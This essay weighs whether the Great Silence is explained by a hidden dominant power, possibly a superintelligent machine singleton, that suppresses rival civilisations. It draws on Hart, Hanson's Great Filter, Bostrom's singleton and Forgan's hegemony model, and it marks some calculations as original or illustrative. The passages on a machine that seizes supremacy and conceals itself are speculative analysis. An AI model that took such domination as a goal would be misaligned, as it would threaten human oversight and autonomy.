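# Whether a dominant intelligence already exists and has suppressed its rivals

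## What the silence, the Great Filter and a singleton are

Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations for more than sixty years, and they have no confirmed sign of one in the sky or in the solar system. This absence is called the Great Silence. One proposed explanation is that a single power, perhaps a superintelligent machine, arose before all others and has since destroyed, confined or forestalled every rival. That explanation draws on two other ideas. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Great Filter* (1998), used that term for whatever makes it extremely improbable that dead matter ever leads to lasting, visible expansion through space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

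### A silent Galaxy with time to spare

The phrase "Great Silence" comes from David Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983). He reasoned that if ships can travel between the stars at well below light speed, space-faring species, or machines acting for them, should pervade the Galaxy, yet nothing suggests that they do. Brin's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (Cato Unbound, 2014) describes the silence as a lack of both signals and observable artefacts.

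The puzzle is more often called the Fermi paradox. At lunch in Los Alamos, most probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, and his companions understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones's 1985 Los Alamos report, *Where Is Everybody?*, contains letters from the three surviving witnesses. Edward Teller remembered little beyond the question and perhaps a remark about the great distances. Herbert York remembered a string of estimates, from the frequency of Earth-like planets to the duration of high technology, which led Fermi to conclude that visitors should have arrived long ago and many times over. York also recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it, but he warned Jones that he was much hazier about this part and that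 Jones should probably discount it.

Robert Gray's *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) relies on this part of York's letter to argue that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. The evidence for that reading is weaker than Gray allows. His claims about the published record are better supported. He found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" before 1977, and the argument it now refers to came from Michael Hart in 1975. A reply to Gray, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), treats the name as a side issue because the problem remains central to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence whatever it is called.

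In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the Galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

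Most of Hart's paper deals with ways of escaping this conclusion. One possibility is that others are on their way and have not had time to arrive. In response, Hart supposed that a civilisation sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and that its colonies then do the same. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier advances at that speed and crosses most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If the pauses last as long as the voyages, the time roughly doubles. Anyone who set out more than 2 million years ago should therefore be here by now. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a civilisation still on its way must have started within the last five-thousandth of the Galaxy's history. Hart thought this possible but a remarkable coincidence.

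Hart also rejected the idea that the journey is too hard. A ship powered by nuclear fusion would have to leave with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he called a modest requirement. Visits in the distant past would not explain why none of the visitors stayed. That left what he called sociological explanations, in which extraterrestrials could come but choose not to, or destroy themselves first. Hart objected that such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation in the Galaxy at every stage of its history. A species devoted to contemplation might lose interest in it in a thousand years, and its restraint would not stop other species from travelling.

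Gray denies that this is a paradox. Hart's argument holds only if interstellar travel is feasible, the Galaxy fills quickly, Earth is among the settled worlds and the settlement lasts for many millions of years, and any of these conditions may be false. Gray adds that radio searches had covered only a small part of the spectrum, so silence on the channels already searched is weak evidence about the rest. These are fair objections to Hart's certainty, but the puzzle remains for anyone who finds his assumptions likely.

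### Probes that copy themselves

Hart wrote mainly about crewed ships. In 1980, Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. A probe would land on a planet, moon or asteroid, mine raw materials, set up a factory and build several new probes, which would fly to other stars and do the same. The civilisation that launched it would have to build only the first probe. If every probe made two copies, the thirty-seventh generation would outnumber the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, so the time needed to reach them all depends mostly on how fast the probes fly and how long they take to build.

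Bostrom (2008) estimates in *Where Are They?* that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would take a couple of million years to colonise every planet in the Galaxy, and that probes ten times slower would take perhaps twenty million. Tipler assumed the rockets of his own day and estimated less than 300 million years, which is still only three per cent of the Galaxy's age.

Nobody has yet built such a machine. Alex Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, traces the first concept to Robert Freitas, who in 1980 imagined a fusion-powered starship delivering a 450-tonne robotic factory, with excavators, chemical processors and assembly robots, that would grow to full capacity after landing. Ellery, an engineer, believes that humans will soon have the technology, and points to electric motors that his group has 3D-printed. A motor is a long way from a factory that can reproduce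 itself, however, and Gray also doubts that Tipler's machines could keep following their instructions for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving, as they would have to. Other civilisations may have had far longer than we have to solve these problems, though. Ellery cites an estimate that stars in the part of the Galaxy best suited to life are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun.

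### The Great Filter

Hanson extended the puzzle from the Galaxy to the whole visible universe and asked at what point matter on its way to becoming a space-faring civilisation usually fails. He set out the path in nine steps, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. a suitable star system, including organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
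5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the point where humanity now stands
9. a colonisation explosion, in which a civilisation spreads outward from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy

Hanson expects some civilisations at the eighth step to go on to the ninth, because life on Earth has tended to fill every niche it could, and because a few willing colonists are enough even if the rest of their society prefers to stay home. He also expects the effects to be visible, since colonists would surround stars with solar collectors or take the stars apart for material. But astronomers have had great success in explaining what they see by lifeless physical processes. At least one of the steps must therefore be very improbable, however plausible biologists' and social scientists' accounts of each step may be.

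How improbable depends on how much of the universe could have affected us by now. Light from a star 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and as far as anyone knows nothing travels faster, so nothing that happened there 500 years ago can have affected Earth yet. Our past light cone consists of all the places and times from which light, and so any influence, could have reached us by now. It includes the recent past of nearby stars but only the remote past of distant galaxies. A civilisation that arose outside it may be expanding now, and the Great Silence is not evidence against that.

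Hanson's technical appendix turns the idea into an estimate. Let F(t) be the probability, per unit of volume, that a region of space has launched a colonisation explosion by time t after the Big Bang. If explosions spread at close to the speed of light, one that starts r light-years away needs about r years to get here. Adding up the regions at every distance gives the expected number that should have arrived by time T:

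∫₀ᵀ 4πr² F(T − r) dr

Hanson sets T at a million years before the present, which leaves the colonists time to make visible changes. Since none seem to have come, the expected number is unlikely to be much more than one. The visible universe contains roughly 10²² stars, so the chance that a given star produces such an explosion is unlikely to be much greater than 1 in 10²². If colonists travelled more slowly, those from fewer stars would have had time to reach us, and the filter would not need to be so strong.

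The calculation does not show where on the path the improbability lies. If it lies in the early steps, so that life, complex cells or intelligence hardly ever arises, the filter is behind us and humanity is one of the very few exceptions, or the only one. If it lies between the eighth step and the ninth, the filter is ahead of us, and nearly all civilisations that reach our stage never go on to expand. The improbability may also be spread over both stretches. Hanson concludes that the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects must be, which is why Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars lifeless. Bostrom also argues that a filter ahead of us would have to stop virtually every civilisation, which rules out asteroid impacts because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly all civilisations discover and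 hardly any survive.

Hanson uses an example about locks to show why the time each step took on Earth doesn't reveal which steps were hardest. A burglar has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error, and on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost never succeed, but when he does, the third lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. This is because he can finish within the hour only if every hard lock happens to open quickly. Observers on a planet where evolution succeeded are in the same position, so they may be able to tell from the fossil record that a step was hard, but not how hard.

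Hanson reads that record as consistent with seven to nine hard biological steps. He takes nine and adds two more obstacles, the need for the right kind of planet and the risk that humanity destroys itself. If one case in a hundred gets past each obstacle, one in 10²² gets past all eleven, which is the figure needed to explain the silence. A filter that lies mostly in the past could therefore be strong enough. Hanson thinks the past is the most likely place for it, because the origins of life and intelligence are the steps he thinks we understand least.

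### The singleton

The concept of a singleton belongs to a different discussion, about how power might be organised in the long run. In Bostrom's account, it is a world order with an agency at the top that can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

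The definition does not specify what kind of agency this is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else was powerful enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom's least familiar example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose its followers must favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code, and can tell who else does, the remaining people gain by joining. If the code spreads to everyone and prescribes enough to produce coordinated action by the whole society, that society is a singleton, even without a ruler. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does. All these singletons could solve global coordination problems, such as preventing an arms race or a scramble to colonise space.

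A singleton is supreme only within its own reach. Bostrom points out that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, so long as they are too far apart for any causal contact. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, because they could challenge it.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life that originated on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely than not. He cites the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions, and he expects better surveillance and artificial intelligence to further it, though he allows that cryptography may work against central control. The hypothesis makes no claim about life elsewhere, and the evidence for it, which all concerns human history and technology,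 has no direct bearing on what may have happened around other stars.

The claim that a singleton already rules some region of space concerns the past and present, and it could be true even if humanity never unites. Here, a dominant power means such a singleton that prevents rivals within its reach from expanding or being seen. The claim is weak unless it specifies the region. A dominant power in a galaxy outside our past light cone could not have affected anything we observe, so its existence would not help explain the Great Silence.

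A further claim is that a singleton already exists on Earth. It might be an outpost of a dominant power from elsewhere, or human civilisation might have produced it, in which case extraterrestrials need not exist. States compete for territory and set their own taxes, which looks like evidence against a singleton, although Bostrom remarks that a machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life.

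The prediction about Earth's future can also conflict with the claim about a region of space. If an alien dominant power has the Earth within its reach, no world government that humans set up could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition while that power lasts.

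## The argument from silence to a dominant power, and its place in the Great Filter

The idea that a dominant power keeps the sky quiet is at least as old as the debate about Hanson's filter, since a contributor to an internet mailing list proposed it in 1996 in a message headed *Re: The Great Filter*. The contributor suggested that the first race to evolve within a billion light years might value conservation very highly, and might eliminate every younger race or confine it to its home world. It might shield those worlds from radio signals so that their inhabitants never learned of anyone else, and it might keep only a few cities in each galaxy, which we could easily have missed.

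Conservation is only one possible motive, and fear of competitors would serve as well. Whatever the motive, the argument has six premises:

1. Other technological civilisations arose before ours, within our past light cone.
2. At least one of them was able to expand between the stars.
3. The first to do so gained control of its region before any serious rival arose.
4. It has since prevented every rival there from expanding or being seen.
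5. Neither its expansion nor its enforcement has left a trace that we would have noticed.
6. It has let humanity come into existence and survive until now.

If all six premises are true, we should expect the silence we observe. But we cannot infer from the silence that they are true, because an empty Galaxy would be silent too. The argument's strength therefore depends on how well other possible causes explain the silence. It also depends on all six premises being true together. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole set a chance of only about 12 per cent.

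Some of the premises are also in tension. The power has to reach every newcomer in its region without visible machinery. It also has to stop all of them, yet it has left alone a species that has been broadcasting for a century. These premises don't contradict each other, but an explanation that makes one easier to believe often makes another harder to believe.

### One enforcer instead of many agreements

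The hypothesis has an advantage over most other explanations of the silence, which fail if a single civilisation behaves differently from the rest. Brin made this into a test in his 1983 review with his principle of non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Hart's objection to sociological explanations follows from this principle, and Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, raises the same objection to behavioural explanations in general.

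Hanson applies a similar standard to several proposals by astronomers. Carl Sagan and William Newman claimed that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their territorial aggression. Michael Papagiannis claimed that only those that gave up material growth would survive. Hanson allows that such developments could account for a small part of the filter. To account for much of it, they would almost always have to follow from situations like ours, and he finds no reason in the astronomers' work to expect that.

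A little arithmetic shows how much a single enforcer helps. Let N be the number of other civilisations, p the chance that any one of them becomes visible if nothing stops it, and s the chance that some common cause hides them all. The chance of silence is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ᴺ

If 1,000 civilisations each have an independent 99 per cent chance of staying out of sight, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a common cause that would hide them all raises this to just over 5 per cent, more than a thousand times as high. A dominant power would be such a cause, because its one decision, once enforced, would replace a thousand independent ones. But the 5 per cent is an assumption, and nothing in the calculation favours it over one in a billion, so a defender still has to argue for the power's existence on other grounds.

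Science Frontiers, a digest of scientific anomalies, quotes Brin's conclusion that some of the few hypotheses consistent with both observation and his principle of non-exclusiveness are "depressing to consider". These include probes that kill newcomers and waves of settlers that ruin the planets they pass through. He also offered a gentler possibility, in which an early and long-lived culture taught later space-faring species to respect young worlds. This would also be a common cause, though it relies on tradition rather than force.

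The advantage shrinks as the region to be explained grows. Hanson considers a first civilisation with a strong and stable central government that wants to preserve the natural appearance of the universe. It might impose this preference on all latecomers by spreading very fast. He thinks this would require travel faster than light. Without it, civilisations that began far apart would develop separately, and the universe would look natural only if the great majority favoured conservation on their own and this didn't put them at a great military disadvantage against civilisations that exploit everything they reach.

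A power confined to the Milky Way would explain the silence here, but not why other galaxies look equally natural. If each has its own hidden ruler, a great many independent rulers have all chosen concealment, which is the kind of coincidence the hypothesis was meant to remove. If the other galaxies are empty instead, civilisations are probably rare here too, and our own Galaxy may never have contained a rival to suppress.

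### Whether others arose before us

The usual case for earlier civilisations rests on the number of stars. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), even a tiny chance of aliens per star should mean thousands of civilisations near us. People often use the Drake equation to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

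*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, 2018) argues that the apparent conflict with the silent sky comes from mishandling this product. People use one best guess for each factor and treat the result as what they should expect. If the factors are very uncertain, that result can be far from typical.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the point with a toy model. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best single guess for each, 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. If we instead let each factor vary over its whole range, the average is still 100, but much of it comes from a minority of combinations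 in which most factors are high. In many others, two or three factors are close to zero and make the product far smaller. Across all combinations, the galaxy is empty 21.45 per cent of the time.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then collected published estimates of the real factors and combined them at random, which gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The published estimates cover a narrower range than the science justifies, so they repeated the calculation with ranges of their own. For example, they let the lifetime of a civilisation lie anywhere from 100 years to 10 billion years, with each factor of ten equally likely. The origin of life has by far the widest range. Nobody knows whether it needed an ocean or a pocket of brine, or how improbable the chemical transition was, and the uncertainty about its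 rate may exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. With these ranges, the chance that we are alone rose to 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

These figures describe what to expect before looking at the sky. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then updates them by an amount that depends on what one takes the silence to rule out. A failed search of about 1,000 stars raises the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52 to 53 per cent, while Hart's argument from settlement raises it to 99.6 per cent. For the observable universe, the updated probability ranges from 39 to 85 per cent.

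Someone who believes in a hidden dominant power cannot accept the higher figures, which rest on the assumption that a settled Galaxy would look settled. The lower figures do not depend on that assumption, and they still weaken the case for such a power. If there was an even chance that nobody else was there to begin with, an empty sky is unsurprising and requires no ruler to explain it.

In a favourable review of the paper, Lumina, a firm that promotes the explicit modelling of uncertainty, calls the mistake the "Flaw of Averages". One partly fair objection is that combining other people's guesses about alien life cannot turn them into evidence, but the paper uses them only to make a limited point. The published guesses probably lean towards optimism, since people who expect to find nobody write fewer papers on the subject, and even so they leave a large chance of an empty Galaxy.

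A more serious difficulty is that the estimated chance of being alone depends heavily on the range used for the origin of life. Anyone with good reason to think that life starts easily should use a much narrower range, which would lower that chance. One possible reason, mentioned in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), is that life on Earth seems to have started quickly once conditions allowed. Earth has had plenty of liquid water for over 4 billion years, and life was present more than 3.8 billion years ago.

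That evidence is weaker than it looks because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some places and times contain observers. Every observer lives on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are. If intelligence then takes billions of years to evolve, observers will tend to find that life began early on their own planet, since a late start would usually leave too little time for them to evolve. A very wide range seems justified until somebody finds a second origin of life or makes one in a laboratory.

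The 52 per cent figure does not apply directly to the premise about earlier civilisations, because the Drake equation counts civilisations that exist at the same time. A galaxy in which thousands had risen and vanished, each after a few centuries, could still count as empty today. The premise requires only that others arose at some point before us. On the same assumptions, the chance that none ever did must therefore be lower than 52 per cent, perhaps much lower. Whether the premise is true remains an open question that the large number of stars cannot settle.

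### Whether any of them could expand

Hart and Tipler's argument that nobody else exists assumes that interstellar travel is possible. The dominant-power hypothesis makes the same assumption, because a civilisation that cannot leave its own star cannot police others. If interstellar travel is impossible for everyone, that alone would explain the absence of visitors.

Even if probes moved from star to star no faster than the Voyager spacecraft, they could have reached every star in the Galaxy within 2 billion years, according to a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright reported by Centauri Dreams.

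*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) nonetheless disputes that anyone would complete the journey. If other civilisations face development problems like ours, they cannot sustain exponential growth, and those that try may collapse before they have gone far. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that intelligent life is common but denies that it must spread into every available space as other organisms do, according to Astronomy's *Why we aren't alone in the universe*.

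Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that every civilisation would refrain from expanding. Most of the available matter and energy is in space, and it would be useful for almost any project, from temples to supercomputers. A civilisation that preferred to stay at home might also change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to affect the argument. Limits on growth are less severe for self-replicating probes than for a population on one planet, because each generation of probes uses the material of a new star system.

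Still, the claim that at least one civilisation would expand depends on how many there are. If each has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, at least one among 1,000 almost certainly will, but the chance that at least one among five will is only about 5 per cent. The doubts that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord raise about how many civilisations arose therefore also apply to this premise.

### Where a suppressor fits among Hanson's steps

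A power that stops newcomers from leaving their home systems acts between Hanson's eighth step, where humanity stands, and his ninth, the colonisation explosion, so for any civilisation that arises late, this filter lies ahead. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra likewise include "deadly probes" among the possible late filters. They also cite the astronomer Milan Ćirković's broad definition of a late filter as anything that keeps an existing civilisation from commanding ever greater amounts of energy, which covers outside interference as well as nuclear war.

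The power itself is the exception, because it got through every step on the list up to a civilisation like ours and then spread far enough to control others. Hanson's ninth step combines spreading with visible change, but the dominant-power hypothesis holds that one civilisation has spread without causing visible change. Hanson expects that an expansion too large for any single disaster to destroy could be stopped only by another of similar strength, so an accident is unlikely to explain why we do not see the power.

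Hanson lists ways a living universe could look dead. Engineering on the scale of stars may be impossible. The best structures for using a star's energy may leave its appearance unchanged. Advanced life may live mainly in dark matter, or astronomers may be wrong about which objects are natural. He thinks all of these are less plausible than hard steps in biology. Using them to explain why we don't see a dominant power also creates a problem, because they would hide ordinary colonists just as well. If advanced technology always looks like lifeless matter, the stars could be full of rival civilisations that nobody has suppressed, and only Earth's undisturbed state would need explaining. The hypothesis of a dominant power is most useful if expansion is normally conspicuous and this one power takes care to avoid being seen.

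A suppressor would also change what the silence implies about the early steps. Hanson's figure of 1 in 10²² per star points to an extremely hard step only if every star has an independent chance. If the first civilisation to expand stops all the others, their failures have one cause, and life and intelligence could be common. Concluding that the early steps are hard would then require other evidence.

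An internal limit is a singleton that stops only the civilisation that produced it from expanding. Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes one, a permanent totalitarian regime that uses new surveillance and mind-control technologies to prevent revolution. Hanson also mentions a permanent ban on colonisation, which he groups with self-destruction as humanity's last obstacle. He thinks a society could escape the ordinary pressure to expand only through global control over reproduction, which would require at least a strong world government that regulated child-bearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

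An internal limit does not require anything to be hidden, since a civilisation that never left home has nothing in space to conceal. It also does not require one civilisation to have arisen before the others. Its weakness, by Brin's principle, is that every civilisation would need a limit of its own, because a single exception would fill the Galaxy. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis would not remove this weakness, even if it held for other species as well as for us. A singleton could make a ban on expansion binding on its whole civilisation, but it could equally well order expansion, and nothing would make the singletons of different worlds choose alike, whether governments or machines were in charge. External suppression requires only one decision to prevent expansion, but the suppressor would have to hide an organisation that reaches many stars.

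### How far silence supports the hypothesis

Several causes could produce the same silence, and Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change one's confidence in each. The probability of a hypothesis given the silence is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of silence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses.

The numbers in the following example are invented to illustrate the method. The observation is that the sky is silent and Earth is undisturbed. "All fail early" means other civilisations arose but ended or stalled, for reasons of their own, before they could expand.

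| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of what we see | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one else | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 55.7% |
| All fail early | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 41.7% |
| Hidden dominant power | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 1.9% |
| Visible expanders | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.7% |

In the example, the silence nearly eliminates the visible expanders, which started at 40 per cent. Almost all of that probability shifts to hypotheses that predict the silence better, such as an empty Galaxy, which would certainly look this way, and a Galaxy of early failures, which very probably would. The probability of a dominant power falls from 5 per cent to about 1.9 per cent, because a power that tries to hide has only a one-in-five chance of leaving the Galaxy looking as it does.

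If the power's concealment were certain to succeed, the probability that the power exists would rise to about 8.6 per cent. Silence supports the existence of a dominant power only if such a power is more likely to produce silence than the competing hypotheses are on average, weighted by their prior probabilities. Here that average is about 0.56.

Specifying a power whose concealment never fails gets the hypothesis above the line, but does not by itself raise its final probability. Only some of the powers that try to hide would succeed completely. If one in five would, the more specific hypothesis starts at 1 per cent instead of 5. Its product is still 0.01, so it still ends at about 1.9 per cent. The added detail improves the prediction but lowers the starting probability, unless there is independent reason to think that any dominant power would hide perfectly.

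The result also depends on the prior probability of an empty Galaxy. Someone confident that civilisations are common and expansive might give 5 per cent to no one else, 10 per cent to early failure, 5 per cent to the dominant power and 80 per cent to visible expanders. With the same chances of silence as before, the probability of a dominant power now rises slightly, to 6.3 per cent, because most of the prior probability was on visible expanders, which would probably have been seen. This helps to explain why the hypothesis appeals most to people who think the Galaxy should be full. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord weaken the hypothesis mainly by giving reasons not to start from that belief.

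### Whether finding life elsewhere would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom considers how discovering life on Mars would change these probabilities. If life began independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy, so its origin cannot be the hard step. More of the filter must then come later. If the Martian life were only simple microbes, the hard step could still be the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence. Fossils of a many-celled organism would rule out more of the steps in our evolutionary past, and fossils of something like a vertebrate would rule out most of them. Bostrom thinks that more advanced fossils would be worse news.

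The argument works only if life on Mars began independently. Hanson points out that if life began on either Mars or Earth and spread to the other, we would know little more than before. Without the discovery of an independent origin, the silence is less ominous than Bostrom's essay may suggest. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that the silence lowers estimates of how often life and intelligence arise far more than it lowers estimates of how long civilisations last, because the first are uncertain by about a hundred powers of ten and the second by only about seven. An independent origin on Mars would remove much of that reassurance.

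Finding independent life on Mars would also make a dominant power more likely, because there would more probably be civilisations to produce one and rivals for it to suppress. In the invented example, suppose that such life is ten times as likely under each of the three hypotheses with other civilisations as it is if there is no one else. Starting from the last column of the table, the discovery would raise the probability of a dominant power from 1.9 to about 3.7 per cent, and that of early failure from 42 to about 84 per cent. Most of the added risk would therefore come from dangers that civilisations create for themselves, because the discovery is equally likely whether they destroy themselves or a dominant power suppresses them.

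The two possibilities call for different responses. Hanson suggests that if our prospects look bleak, we might protect ecosystems even if this slows economic growth somewhat, and take more care with physics experiments that could destroy the world. These precautions could help if civilisations usually ruin themselves, but they would not get us past a power that stops everyone who tries to leave. Our future would then depend on that power's policy, and on whether we could change the policy or avoid being noticed.

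Hanson thinks a radio signal would generally be bad news as well, and worse the closer its source, because it would show that civilisations like ours are common and yet do not expand. He makes an exception for the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced life is already all around us and leaves some places alone. Microbes on Mars would make a hidden dominant power somewhat more credible, but an ordinary signal from another young civilisation would be evidence against one that prevents its rivals from being seen. Either the power does not exist, or its control does not extend to that civilisation, or it does not mind if its subjects hear one another.

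## Whether the first civilisation could take control before rivals arose

The third premise of the argument is that the first civilisation to expand gained control of its region before any serious rival arose. To test it, we need to compare the time between the first civilisation's rise and the next one's with the time that signals or probes need to travel between them.

Suppose two civilisations arise 16 kiloparsecs (about 52,200 light years) apart, on opposite sides of the Galaxy and each about as far from its centre as the Sun. If the older one has a lead of one million years, its radio signals arrive almost 950,000 years before the younger one arises. Its probes, if they travel at a tenth of light speed, take 522,000 years and also arrive before then. At a hundredth of light speed they take 5.2 million years, which gives the younger civilisation 4.2 million years to arm itself and send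 out its own probes.

### How long the first would be alone

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, estimated the gap between the first civilisation and the next by repeatedly simulating the arrival of civilisations with random dates. He wanted to know whether the first could set an example that all the others followed, which might explain why nobody contacts us. Forgan (2011) reports in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* that Hair assumed arrival times follow a bell curve and found that the first civilisation might be alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years. That is fifteen times as long as Bostrom's slower probes would take to colonise every planet in the Galaxy.

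The gap is long because a bell curve has thin tails. Most civilisations arrive near the average date, but the earliest few are far apart in time, even if thousands come later. Hair's result therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, defends the bell curve using the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent influences roughly tends towards this shape. But the theorem is a much poorer guide to the far tails of the curve than to its middle, and the first civilisation's lead depends on the early tail.

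The table gives the chance that a second civilisation arises before anything from the first can reach it. These are original calculations, not published results. They assume that civilisations are scattered at random in a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years. "Steady" means that civilisations arise at a constant average rate over 5 billion years.

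| What the first sends | Bell curve, 10,000 civilisations | Steady, 10,000 civilisations | Steady, 100 civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 0.01% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Probes at a tenth of light speed | 0.1% | 46% | 0.7% |
| Probes at a hundredth of light speed | 0.8% | 95% | 6% |

If the times at which civilisations arise follow the bell curve, or if civilisations are few, the first nearly always has enough time to take control. If 10,000 civilisations arise at a steady rate, the average gap between them is only 500,000 years, and even probes travelling at a tenth of light speed arrive too late almost half the time. So a crowded Galaxy makes it more likely that somebody came before us, but can make it less likely that the first civilisation had enough time.

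Civilisations might arise even closer together in time if some event kept resetting evolution across the whole Galaxy, so that many planets started again at once. Gamma-ray bursts, which are stellar explosions, are one candidate. Forgan doubts they could do this, because each burst sterilises planets only within a few kiloparsecs.

Hair and Forgan count a civilisation as beginning when it can receive interstellar messages. A species with one radio telescope is hardly a serious rival, so probes that arrive somewhat late might still prevail, though it is uncertain how late they could be. Hanson allows up to a million years for our descendants to reach the point of explosive expansion. Even that much extra time would not be enough for the slowest probes in the example above, which arrive 4.2 million years late. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, think that a civilisation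 could go from acquiring dangerous technologies to launching its probes in a few decades, in which case late probes would almost never prevail.

### Forgan's test of a chain of cultures

Forgan's 2011 paper adds distance to Hair's analysis. For each civilisation and the next one to arise, it calculates a hegemony parameter:

H = c²(gap)² − (distance)²

Here c is the speed of light, and hegemony means one civilisation's lasting influence over all that arise after it. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the newcomer is able to receive it; if H is zero, it arrives just as the newcomer becomes able to. If H is negative, the newcomer develops without having heard from its predecessor. Forgan imagined a "chain of culture" in which each civilisation passes its outlook to the next, so a single negative value breaks the chain.

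He first tried this on a toy model, with civilisations scattered at random over the ring used for the table above and arrival dates drawn from a bell curve. He used five sets of parameters and ran each 10,000 times. Three sets had a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years and contained 100, 1,000 and 10,000 civilisations. The other two had 10,000 civilisations and standard deviations of 1 billion and 650 million years. In one of the sets with 10,000 civilisations, the first spent up to about 2 billion years alone. Yet H swung rapidly between positive and negative along the chain, and its average was consistent with zero. Forgan reports the same behaviour in all five sets.

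He then used 30 simulated galaxies with star formation, chemistry and structure based on the Milky Way's. In a "Rare Earth" version, with strict conditions for complex life, the gaps were as long as 300 million years, but every run contained at least one break. In a more crowded version, gaps were typically under a million years and H was negative almost throughout. Forgan concluded that total hegemony usually breaks down, even in a sparsely populated galaxy, and that several partial hegemonies are more likely.

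Forgan's conversion of H into years has a units problem. He measures distance in kiloparsecs and time in millions of years, and light covers about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years. By his rule, the older civilisation can broadcast to the newcomer's planet for √H/c million years before anyone there can listen. He reports values of H of about 2,000 early in the Rare Earth runs and converts them to about 50 million years. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45, and 45 divided by 307 is about 0.15, so the lead should be about 150,000 years. To get 50 million, light would have to cover only about one kiloparsec in a million years, roughly 300 times slower than it does.

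The mistake may affect more than this one conversion. At the true speed of light, a gap of 300 million years, like the longest in the Rare Earth runs, should give an H of about 8.5 billion. Forgan describes hegemonies with an H of 2,000 as well established, which suggests that the simulations themselves used the wrong speed and so counted breaks where signals would have arrived in time. The publisher's page for Forgan's paper shows no correction.

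The toy model is simple enough to recompute, though what follows is again an original estimate. For N civilisations whose arrival dates have standard deviation σ, the expected number of broken links is roughly

N²d / (2√π σc)

where d is the average distance between two sites, about 10.3 kiloparsecs. With 100 civilisations this gives 0.06, so the chain holds from end to end in about 94 runs out of 100. With 1,000 civilisations, about 6 of the 999 links break, and only about one run in 500 has no break at all. With 10,000 civilisations, between roughly 600 and 1,300 links break, depending on how closely the arrivals are bunched.

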